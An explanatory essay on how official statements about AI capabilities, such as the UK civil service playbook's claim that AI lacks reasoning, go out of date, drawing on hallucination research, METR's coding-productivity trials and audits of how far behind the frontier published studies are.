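# How official statements about what AI can do become outdated, and what follows when they are wrong

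## What an official statement about AI is, and the ways it can be wrong

Governments, courts and scientific panels publish guidance on artificial intelligence (AI), and much of it includes short statements of what the technology can and cannot do. Civil servants, judges and members of the public use those statements to decide which work to give an AI tool and how much to trust the result. The guidance can stay in force much longer than the months it takes the tools to change.

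Two sentences from British guidance are typical. The UK Government (2025) wrote in its playbook for civil servants that "AI systems currently lack reasoning and contextual awareness". The UK Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales, says in effect that current public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". What would make each of them false?

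Whether the civil service sentence can be tested depends on what "reasoning" means. If it means working through an unfamiliar problem in steps and getting the right answer, an examiner could write some new problems, give them to an AI system and mark the results. Because the sentence is about AI systems in general, one system that passed would prove it wrong. If "reasoning" means something that goes on inside a mind, no exam would show whether the sentence is true.

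The sentence in the judges' guidance is easier to test. Chatbots and barristers could each analyse the same twenty legal problems, and judges could then read the analyses without names and pick the ones that persuade them. The word "convincing" needs some care, because the guidance also lists as a sign of AI use writing that seems highly persuasive at first but turns out to be full of obvious errors. Presumably the word means convincing after a careful read. The sentence is also limited to "current" chatbots, meaning those of October 2025. A good result from a later chatbot would show that the sentence was out of date, but not whether it was wrong when it was written.

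### Terms for official claims

An institutional statement is a claim of fact by a body that expects others to rely on what it says. A capability claim is a claim that AI systems can or cannot do something. Both sentences above this paragraph are institutional statements and capability claims.

Capability claims are either dated observations or general claims. A dated observation is a result tied to a named system, a setup and a date. For example, on 11 May 2025 the language model DeepSeek-V3, used through its app, gave three wrong dates for one researcher's birthday. A general claim, such as "language models make up birthdays", is about "AI" or "language models" and names no system or date. It is much easier to remember and repeat, but it doesn't tell readers whether the tool they use will make up birthdays.

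A hedge is wording that marks doubt, disagreement or a limit on a claim. "Currently" in the playbook is a weak hedge, because it implies that things may change but doesn't help readers find out whether they have. "Public" in the judges' guidance is a stronger hedge, because it leaves out the specialist tools that law firms buy.

A statement is outdated if it fitted the evidence when it was made but no longer does. A reversal occurs when an institution replaces its advice with advice that contradicts it, as health authorities did on peanuts for infants and on masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. An institution that lets an outdated statement stand, or deletes it without comment, has not made a reversal.

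### What a test of a language model measures

A language model is a program that developers train on huge amounts of text until it can predict the next word, or part of a word. The most capable AI models available at a given time are called frontier models. A chatbot is a system that combines one or more models with a chat window, filters and often web search. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. Readers of a capability claim need to know which of the two it is about, because a model that gets long division wrong in a bare chat window may get it right with a calculator attached.

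Researchers mostly measure ability with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different systems can be compared on the same test.

Hallucination is the usual name for a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. The birthday above is Adam Kalai's. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the date three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn. They attribute such errors to the way developers grade models, which is much like the way schools grade pupils, with a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday has about one chance in 365 of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none, so training a model to do well on such tests teaches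 it to guess when it doesn't know. Errors on rare facts arise even earlier, in the first stage of training. By their analysis, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only that stage should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

The score also depends on how much computing the tester pays for. Many newer systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes time and money. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. A system that didn't write out steps answered "sugar cube" and explained why each line fitted. A system that did write them out considered a pencil and a candle, rejected both, and answered "coffee bean".

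There is now stronger evidence than a single riddle. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six frontier models on five benchmarks at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers let the models work far past the usual cut-off and measured the work in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

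| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Extended limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (clinical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

Extra computing raised scores a lot in two subjects and hardly at all in the other two. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems. Letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores by 6 to 17 points in all four subjects. Those gains somewhat overstate how useful the models are in practice, because the testers gave credit if any attempt was right, while a user given four different answers may not know which one is right.

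As the limit rose on FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving. A test with a low limit that was roughly accurate for a 2025 model can therefore understate what its successor can do, and an official who reruns the old test every year to stay current will miss some of the progress.

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) borrows from cognitive science the distinction between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, how well someone does on a particular occasion. A student can fail by panicking despite knowing the material, or pass by cheating. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to test formats. A model that cannot answer in the required form may still show the ability in the probabilities it assigns. Benchmarks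 can also overstate ability. Some models have seen the questions in training, and Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an AI agent wrote code that worked but needed a lot of human repair before anyone could use it.

Failed tests are evidence that AI cannot do a task, and repeated failure under generous conditions is good evidence. But the testers know only that they could not get a particular system to do the task with the setup they used at the time. "AI cannot do it" is a much broader claim, and Bengio and colleagues say it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something.

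### Four kinds of failure

The example sentences here are invented, to keep the differences clear.

Some statements are wrong when they are written, rather than becoming outdated later. An example would be the sentence "Language models cannot write working computer code" in guidance from late 2025. Most experts by then agreed that the models could do this for small, well-defined jobs, so the writers could have avoided the error by asking an expert.

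Other statements are correct when written but later become false. One example is "AI cannot reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad", from a 2023 leaflet. This was true until July 2025, when models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved enough problems for gold. If there was a mistake, it was that the leaflet was still on the website in August 2025 without a warning to readers.

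A statement can also rest on evidence about a weaker system than the one the reader will use. For example, "AI chatbots get one legal question in three wrong" might accurately summarise a test of a free chatbot with no web search. It would still mislead a solicitor who uses a paid product that looks up each case in a law database, even on the day of publication and however recent the test. This problem is easy to confuse with a statement becoming outdated, but the remedy is to name the system tested, not to set a review date.

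Finally, some statements are worded so that no test could settle them, such as "AI produces text without true understanding." Failing an exam would seem to confirm this, but a system that passed could still be said to have done so without true understanding. The playbook comes close to this when it explains hallucination by saying that models work "without an actual understanding of the content". Philosophers have real arguments about such claims, which may even be true. But a civil servant who reads one as a forecast may take it to mean that a tool won't notice when two clauses of a contract contradict each other, which the claim doesn't address.

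A statement can fail in more than one way, depending on how people read it. "AI systems currently lack reasoning" is untestable if "reasoning" means an inner experience, but evidence could refute it if "reasoning" means something an examiner can mark. Someone defending the statement can switch to the untestable reading when the evidence goes against them, which is a good reason for an institution to choose one meaning before it publishes.

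### Factual claims and rules of conduct

Official documents often combine factual claims, such as "Chatbots cannot analyse law", with rules of conduct, such as "Check every citation", which cannot be true or false. The judges' guidance, for instance, contains the line about unconvincing analysis and also requires judges to check the accuracy of anything an AI tool gives them before they rely on it. If the claim turns out to be wrong, does the rule still apply?

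Usually it does not, and court filings show why. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court cases in which someone relied on material that AI had made up. It held 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth, and largely credits better models and tools for the decline. These are raw counts, which would also fall if lawyers became more careful. Less use of AI is an unlikely cause. In a survey cited in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), 96% of summer associates (law students on placement at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year before.

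If the tools improved until only one citation in a hundred was fake, a brief with thirty citations would still have about a 26% chance of containing at least one fake, assuming the errors are independent. At one in a thousand, the chance would be about 3%. Looking up thirty cases takes an afternoon at most, and a fake one can lead to sanctions, as it did for two New York lawyers in 2023. The rule is therefore worth keeping even at error rates far below the ones that prompted it.

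The error rate will not reach zero either. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The proof doesn't show how often errors occur, so it doesn't support a claim that chatbots are bad at law, but the rule is justified if errors occur at all. Lawyers are also responsible for what they submit to a court, whatever tool they used and however good it is.

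Some rules, however, lose their justification when the claim behind them is wrong. The judges' guidance lists legal analysis among the tasks it does not recommend for AI, and the only reason it gives there is that the chatbots do it unconvincingly. Checking citations also has limits, since it will catch an invented case but miss what Hicks describes as arguments that quietly hurt the client.

### Calibration

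Calibration is the match between how often people expect a source or tool to be right and how often it is. If a user expects a tool to be right 50% of the time and it is right 85% of the time, the user's estimate is 35 percentage points too low. Trusting a tool less than its accuracy warrants is called under-reliance, and it will lead this user to redo a lot of work that was fine. Someone who expected 95% from the same tool would be 10 points too high, which is over-reliance and lets errors through.

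A single accuracy figure can understate how well an AI tool does one task and overstate how well it does another. If the tool is right on 95% of summaries and 75% of citations, and a user asks for equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy is 85%. A user who expects 85% on both tasks will trust the summaries too little and the citations too much.

The rule about checking also helps here, because checking answers produces data. If 34 of 40 checked answers are correct, there is little reason to keep expecting 50% accuracy, because a tool that was right half the time would do at least that well only about four times in a million.

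## How old the evidence is before any guidance cites it

An institution that doesn't test AI tools itself has to rely on published studies for its claims about what they can do. Each result applies to a particular model at a particular time, but the model's name and the date often disappear before the result reaches a reader. This happened to a 2025 trial of AI coding tools even though the researchers were careful.

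### A trial of AI coding tools

METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran the trial between February and June 2025. It paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to do their ordinary work on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to write. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and that the typical project had about 1.1 million lines of code.

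Each programmer listed real jobs, such as bug fixes, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the programmer could use AI on that job. When AI was allowed, they mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet models. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or completed changes, which AI can inflate by writing wordier code. METR avoided this by defining the jobs before the coin flip and measuring how long they took.

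The jobs took 19% longer with AI. The raw difference was 34%, but random assignment put slightly harder jobs on the AI side, and Becker and colleagues corrected for that using the programmers' own predictions.

The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they had taken 19% longer with AI. METR also asked economists and machine learning researchers to predict the result, and their forecasts were even further off, at savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

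Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, so they presumably used it where it didn't help. They already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complicated, and the AI lacked the programmers' unwritten knowledge of them. Its output was also unreliable, and the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Most of these reasons wouldn't apply to a beginner starting a small project with a better model. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising to other settings or future systems.

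### From the paper to the headlines

The paper's title limits the result to "early-2025 AI" and "experienced open-source developers", and the abstract names the editor and the models. But the abstract also includes a much shorter version of the result, "AI tooling slowed developers down", which is easier to quote and has none of those limits.

Reuters' *AI slows down some experienced software developers, study finds* (10 July 2025) kept the qualifier "some" in its headline, and its opening mentioned that the programmers knew the code and used Cursor. It also described the tools as "cutting-edge", which was fair that week but doesn't tell a later reader which tools they were.

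Two weeks later The Star, the Malaysian news site that had carried the Reuters story, ran another story without the hedge. Its headline, *AI is slowing down (not speeding up) software developers, study finds* (2025), is a general claim about AI and software developers. The story's first sentence describes developers who lean on AI as less productive than developers who don't, whereas METR compared the same developers with and without it. Journalists weren't solely responsible for the simplification, since the story quotes METR as saying "AI makes them slower".

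Other outlets reported some of the trial's limits and left out others. The headline of ITPro's *Think AI coding tools are speeding up work?* says the tools are slowing developers down, though the article repeats METR's caution that this was a single snapshot in one setting. Fortune presented the trial as a challenge to the idea that AI makes workplaces more efficient. In January 2026, Bizz Buzz's *Does AI make coders faster?* still called it "a new study", although METR had by then spent five months on a second experiment with newer tools.

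Suppose an official had read only The Star's headline and written "AI tools make programmers slower" in advice to a government IT department. The department could not have known from that advice that the evidence came from 16 people using tools from early 2025.

### What METR could not establish in 2026

In February, METR (2026) reported on the second experiment, which had recruited 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks from August 2025 onwards. The table shows the change in completion time when programmers could use AI. A minus sign means they were faster, and the confidence interval is the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well.

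| Programmers | Tools | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same people | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so on these figures alone AI might have made no difference. METR also thinks the newer figures are unreliable, mostly because of who took part and which jobs they submitted. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to join. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join held back jobs they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One said he avoided jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some programmers from joining.

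These problems probably make AI look less useful than it was, because the people and tasks that stood to gain most were missing. METR concluded that AI was likely speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that it had only very weak evidence of how much more. Part of its case is what participants said in conversation. The first trial is a good reason to discount that, because its 16 programmers thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. A programmer who refuses to work without AI clearly values it, but may still be wrong about whether it saves time.

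*METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) points out that by April people were posting that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. They had quoted the figure for ten people, ignored the interval and left out METR's warning about the data.

METR (2026) also analysed transcripts of seven of its staff using the coding tool Claude Code in January, and estimated that they finished those tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on the real benefit. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as building a dashboard for a project that doesn't need one. METR doubts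 even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, gave the lowest answers of any group.

Faster coding may also not lead to more useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that large gains on individual tasks had only partly carried through to released software, which is consistent with the human steps in between slowing the process. Across four app marketplaces, it found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. An official who asks whether AI makes programmers more productive could therefore get several defensible answers, even for a given date and model.

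### How far behind the frontier the research is

METR's paper at least made clear what the researchers had tested and when, which many papers don't. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched OpenAlex, an open index of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned terms such as "ChatGPT" or "large language model". They found 112,303 records and kept the 18,574 that tested a named model on a practical task and gave a numerical result. The main fields were medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. A language model read the abstracts and sorted the records, and the two researchers checked its work against a sample they had labelled themselves.

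To compare models, Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The index can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. A statistical method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so a model gets more credit for doing well on a hard benchmark. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. If a researcher tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet when GPT-5 was the best publicly available model, the gap would be 20 points. For papers that tested several models, Gringras and Salahshoor used the one with the highest score.

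One point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. It doesn't correspond to one percentage point on any test, and a score of 150 has meaning only relative to other scores. The best available model gained about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026, so one point equals roughly a month of progress at the frontier.

The median gap between the models in the papers and the frontier was 10.45 points, or about ten months of progress, among the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year because the models in the papers were improving only about two-thirds as fast as the frontier. In the first quarter of 2026, the most common main model was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024.

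But the figure of 10.45 depends on a guess about when the tests took place. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could read gave a test date. For the others, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, while assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model that had a score, the median gap was 3.52 points, or between three and four months.

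The smaller number requires no guess about dates because it uses only papers that state one, but those papers may not be typical. In medicine, 28% of papers stated a date, compared with 5% in coding. The typical study was probably between three and ten months behind on the day of the test.

Readers see the paper even later, when it is published. Gringras and Salahshoor also compared newly published papers with the best model available in the month of publication, which requires no assumption about test dates. The average gap was 7.64 points in April 2023 and 22.46 points in April 2026. The 2026 gap is larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, though a minority of papers on very old models raises that average. If the best models keep improving at the same rate, guidance that cites a paper a year after publication adds roughly another 12 points to the gap.

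Slow publishing is one cause, and the choice of model is another. In 4,014 papers, researchers tested a model when a stronger one from the same family, released around the same time, was already available. Most of these papers used GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of GPT-4. Cost and access are plausible reasons, but Gringras and Salahshoor didn't measure either.

### Conclusions about "AI" in general

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw a conclusion about AI or language models as a class, with an interval from 47.3% to 57.9%. The language model that classified the abstracts found such conclusions in about 42% of them, but it missed about a quarter of the ones human coders found, so Gringras and Salahshoor corrected the figure upwards. The odds that an abstract draws such a conclusion rose by about 23% a year.

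This figure counts a general claim the same way whether the researchers tested one weak model or a dozen of the best. A claim based on a dozen of the best models may be quite reasonable, so the figure isn't an error rate.

Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate the risk with an invented medical study. Researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without web search or other tools, and write in the abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads both reasonably concludes that no AI can do it. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't trace any real claim from a paper to a newspaper to a reader, so the audit shows how often abstracts are worded in a way that encourages this mistake, but not how often guidance repeats it.

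Gringras and Salahshoor also stress that a study can be accurate even if it tested a model behind the frontier. A study of GPT-4o can be entirely right about GPT-4o, and a newer model might fail the same test. The only way to find out is to run the test again, which they didn't do. The frontier also isn't always the right comparison. If a hospital's staff use a free chatbot, a study of that chatbot is more useful to them than one of the best model on the market. Gringras and Salahshoor had planned to repeat the analysis with a cheaper set of models as the yardstick, but they lacked the historical prices.

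In the audit, papers that concluded AI was bad at something tested models no more out of date than those tested in papers with positive conclusions.

### The age of the models in days

In a much smaller audit, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) picked 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026 and counted the days from the release of the newest model in each study to the study's appearance. The median was 281 days, with a range from 11 to 939.

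The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review. A recent preprint can still be about old models, though. Three went online on the same day in July 2026, and their newest models were between 455 and 722 days old. One journal article came out only three days after acceptance, but its newest model was already about 287 days old.

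In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one of the model families tested had a newer public version by the time the study appeared. Only seven studies identified the exact version of a model, and only three clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor.

These counts describe 40 studies and can't be extended to the whole field. Iacono chose the studies by hand to cover a wide range of tasks, and no second person checked his coding. All 40 tested an OpenAI model, which may partly reflect how he searched. He wrote the paper in two days with a lot of help from GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and published the coding so that others could correct it. Despite the title, he doesn't estimate a half-life, and says that no general rate of decay follows from the data.

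The 281 days also can't be compared directly with the 10.45 points, because Iacono measures the lag up to publication, while the main figure in *Frontier Lag* measures it only up to the day of the test. Both indicate that the evidence is often well out of date before anyone outside the research team reads it.

### Which claims are most sensitive to new models

Iacono argues that the age of a paper matters less than the kind of claim someone takes from it. He proposes four kinds:

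| Kind of claim | Examples | Effect of newer systems | What researchers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current ability or ranking | Accuracy, pass rates, "AI can" or "AI cannot" | High after a major new model | Date the claim, list newer models and retest if the conclusion might change |
| Behaviour of a product | Refusals, speed, cost, use of tools | High when the product changes | Report the full set-up and say which changes should prompt a review |
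| Patterns and causes of error | Types of mistake, effects of prompts | Varies, as a pattern may outlast a score | Retest typical failures |
| Effects on people and institutions | Trust, learning, workflow | Often slower | Check whether the effect depends on what the model can do |

He offers this as a guide to what needs checking, and hasn't tested it. It seems sensible, and one of his examples shows how much the first kind of claim can change. OpenAI reported scores of 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The tests used different prompts and tools, which may explain part of the difference.

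METR's trial found that AI made programmers 19% slower, a claim about current ability that was in doubt within a year. It also found that the programmers misjudged their own speed. This is a claim about people and may well last longer, and METR still relied on it in 2026 when it decided how far to trust its survey. Sentences like "AI systems currently lack reasoning" are claims about current ability, so official documents are often making the kind of claim that needs checking most.

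### Proposals for better reporting

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. Three items would be compulsory: the exact version of the model, whether the claim is about the frontier or a particular class of model, and whether the model's reasoning mode, which makes it write out intermediate steps, was on. Only 21.2% of the relevant papers with readable full text and 2.2% of the relevant abstracts reported the reasoning mode setting. Reporting all three items would take about two sentences. Journals could reject papers that leave them out, and funders could pay for access to better models.

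The checklist includes the test date, but not as one of its three compulsory items. This is odd, because most of the test dates in the paper's own sample were missing and had to be guessed. A separate specification for the checklist makes the date compulsory, and the two versions have not yet been reconciled.

Iacono also proposes that researchers say at the start what kind of claim they are making and record the full set-up. When a journal accepts the paper, they would add a note on any newer models that might change the conclusion. If the claim is important and likely to change, they would rerun a small set of cases chosen in advance, such as the hardest ones or those where a mistake would be dangerous. The original results would stay in place, with updates as separate dated versions, and the paper would name the event or date that should prompt the next review. This takes much less work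 than repeating every study whenever a company releases a model, but nobody has shown that a small rerun reliably predicts the result of a full one.

Better methods sections would help officials who open the paper but would do little for those who read only the headline. METR's experience shows this, since its paper already gave the models and the months. Iacono's last proposal is to put the system and the date in the sentence that reports the result. This is more promising for guidance because people tend to copy sentences. For METR's trial, the sentence could be: "In early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on familiar projects when they could use AI tools."

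## The UK civil service playbook: "AI systems currently lack reasoning"

The UK Government published its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* on 10 February 2025. The sentence about reasoning appears near the top, under the first of ten principles. That principle is that civil servants should know what AI is and what its limitations are. The sentence doesn't refer to any AI system, test or study.

The Government Digital Service (GDS), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), led the work on the playbook. According to GDS's *Launching the Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025), more than 50 experts from GDS and the rest of DSIT took part, over 20 departments and public bodies contributed, and advisers from industry and universities reviewed the text. The acknowledgements include Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute.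 Some chapters are for specialists who build or buy AI, but the ten principles are for every civil servant who uses it.

### Four things the playbook denies to AI

The playbook states that "AI systems currently lack reasoning and contextual awareness" and, in the same sentence, that their limitations vary with the tool and the setting. These claims don't fit together well, because if limitations vary from tool to tool, some tools may reason better than others, and a civil servant would want to know which.

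The playbook explains hallucination by saying that language models work "without an actual understanding of the content". This explains little, because Kalai and colleagues trace many made-up answers to scoring that rewards a guess over "I don't know", and a student who understands the subject well will also guess under those rules.

In its list of limitations, the playbook's entry on bias says that AI systems "lack consciousness" and that their outputs tend to copy the bias in their training data. The entry joins these claims with "and" rather than "because", but most readers will assume that the first explains the second because both appear under bias. Lack of consciousness is a poor explanation, since recruiters are conscious and can still be biased. A program trained on their past decisions would copy that bias whether or not it was conscious, so the training data is enough to explain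 the problem.

The last denial is about sentience, the capacity to have feelings such as pain. According to the playbook, some systems can "give the appearance of reasoning", but "they are in no way sentient". Whether a system is sentient is a separate question from whether it can reason. A hen can feel pain but can't check a contract, and a chess program can plan many moves ahead without anyone worrying that it suffers. "In no way" is the firmest wording in the list, and the playbook gives no source for it.

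### What experts had already told the department

Twelve days before the playbook came out, Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) had published the first full *International AI Safety Report*, the predecessor of the 2026 edition. It was the work of 96 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. DSIT's AI Safety Institute helped run the secretariat, and the department's chief scientific adviser sat on the panel. The Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, who later launched the playbook, co-signed a foreword that mentioned continuing disagreement among experts. The experts had full control of the report, so it wasn't a statement of DSIT's own views, but the department almost certainly knew about it.

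Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues wrote that some researchers thought these systems "cannot perform genuine logical reasoning" and that expert opinion was mixed. The interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), published the previous May, called the extent of genuine reasoning "contested" and warned that AI researchers often define the word poorly. But it reported a general consensus that AI at the time fell short of human-level reasoning.

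The playbook omits the disagreement about AI reasoning, replacing "mixed" and "contested" with a flat denial. It also drops the comparison with people, so it rules out the possibility that AI systems reason fairly well but below human level. It doesn't define reasoning or warn that a definition is needed. It also cites no evidence for its claim, whereas the experts had described test results pointing both ways.

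The playbook also applies the claim to a wider range of AI. The experts were writing about general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks, whereas the playbook's sentence is about "AI systems", which it says include speech recognition and fraud detection.

None of this proves that anyone at GDS took the experts' wording and cut it down. The January report may well have arrived too late to affect a nearly finished text, but the interim report had been public for almost nine months.

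### The wording of the 2024 framework

The playbook updated and replaced the UK Government's *Generative AI Framework for HMG*, published in January 2024, which dealt mainly with large language models (LLMs). In the framework's foreword, David Knott, the government's chief technology officer, called it "necessarily incomplete and dynamic" because the field was changing quickly and officials planned to update the guidance often.

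A comparison of the two texts shows what happened to some of the qualifications.

| Subject | January 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Context | LLMs "don't inherently possess contextual awareness" | AI systems "currently lack reasoning and contextual awareness" |
| Apparent reasoning | LLMs are "simply predicting the next most plausible word" | LLM-based systems are "in no way sentient" |
| Expertise | LLMs are not true experts "unless specifically trained on specialist data" | LLMs "are not domain experts" |
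| Internet access | Three named chatbots had it "as of October 2023" | Some well-known LLMs "are now able" to use it |
| Bias in training data | LLMs "will replicate" it | LLMs "can replicate" it |

The first row has the most serious change. The 2024 sentence was about language models, and it added that some of them now had access to the internet. The 2025 version is about all AI systems. It drops the word "inherently" and the clause about the internet, and adds "reasoning" to the list of things they lack. The subject probably changed because GDS had revised the ten principles to cover a wider range of technology than generative AI, as the playbook's update log records. The broader claim is much harder to defend, because programs that prove theorems by applying rules of logic are about as old as the term "artificial intelligence", which the playbook dates to 1956.

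On apparent reasoning, the 2024 text warned that language models may produce "inaccurate or poorly-reasoned conclusions", which is useful to an official checking a draft briefing. It also gave a mechanism, next-word prediction, that a reader could investigate and dispute. The sentence about sentience contains no practical warning or mechanism.

The 2025 wording is more careful about bias, and it adds the word "currently". But in the internet row, "now" replaced "As of October 2023", so a reader in 2026 can no longer tell exactly how old the information is.

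### Tests of reasoning

Besides problem-solving and inner experience, "reasoning" has a third meaning, which is reaching an answer by following the logic of the problem rather than by matching it to similar problems in the training data. Much of the research is about this meaning. The two methods are hard to tell apart in routine cases. The difference shows when a case looks routine but includes an unusual fact, and in government work that is often the case that matters.

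*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) studies this question using school mathematics. Researchers can take a word problem, add a sentence that doesn't affect the answer, and see whether the score changes. In a made-up example, Priya picks 40 apples on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, and five of Tuesday's apples are small. How many apples does she have? The answer is 70, because the size of the apples doesn't affect the count. A system that has learned to use every number in the question may subtract the five and answer 65.

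According to Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, two studies found that adding obviously irrelevant sentences to problems greatly reduced models' accuracy. Accuracy fell by 17.5% for a preview version of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. They also cite two studies of multi-step problems. A system that got each step right 95% of the time would solve about 60% of ten-step problems and 36% of twenty-step ones. Accuracy in those studies fell faster than a constant error rate per step would predict, so individual steps also seem to have become less reliable in longer problems.

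There is also a theoretical reason for doubt, because most language models use the Transformer, a design that in principle is limited in how well it can combine simple steps into longer chains. The interim report mentions these limits but says their practical importance is unclear.

Schoolchildren learn that examiners rarely include a number for no reason, so a child who subtracts the five apples may have misjudged what the examiner wanted rather than failed to follow the logic. The same could be true of a model trained on exam questions, which is again the distinction between competence and performance. Researchers would need to give people the same altered problems to find out. The size of the fall in accuracy also matters, because a system that blindly used every number would get nearly all of the altered problems wrong, whereas o1-preview kept most of its accuracy. That looks more like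 unreliable reasoning than no reasoning. It was still a bad result for a tool that someone might use to work out a pension.

Other evidence available in February 2025 was much more favourable to the models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people without a doctorate in the subject can't answer even with the internet, GPT-4 scored 33% in June 2023, slightly better than guessing. GPT-4o reached 49% in May 2024, and o1-preview reached 70% that September, matching experts with a relevant doctorate. The finished o1 also scored high enough in an American mathematics competition to qualify for the national olympiad. In December OpenAI announced early results for o1's successor, o3. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, added a note before publication saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought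 was out of reach.

By then, the playbook's sentence was wrong if "reasoning" means solving unfamiliar problems in steps. Experts disagreed about the third meaning, so the sentence wasn't a fair summary of that research either.

Most of the evidence since then counts against the playbook's statement. The gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 are particularly hard to reconcile with it, because the problems are new each year and the marks are for written proofs, so a lucky answer with a bad argument earns very little. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models kept improving on expert mathematics when they could work for longer, which is hard to explain if the models are only recalling answers.

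An AI tool that can do olympiad problems won't necessarily do well on a messy file. Mathematics is unusually tidy because everything a contestant needs is on the page, which isn't true for an official deciding a planning appeal. The coding tools in METR's 2025 trial had a similar problem because they lacked knowledge that the programmers had never written down. But trouble with missing context doesn't justify the playbook's statement that AI systems in general lack reasoning.

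### What "understanding" could mean

Understanding also has a practical meaning. Someone who understands a tenancy agreement can say what happens if the tenant leaves early, and an examiner can test for this much as a law lecturer would. In this sense, a system can understand one document but not another, or understand a document one day and make a mistake about it the next.

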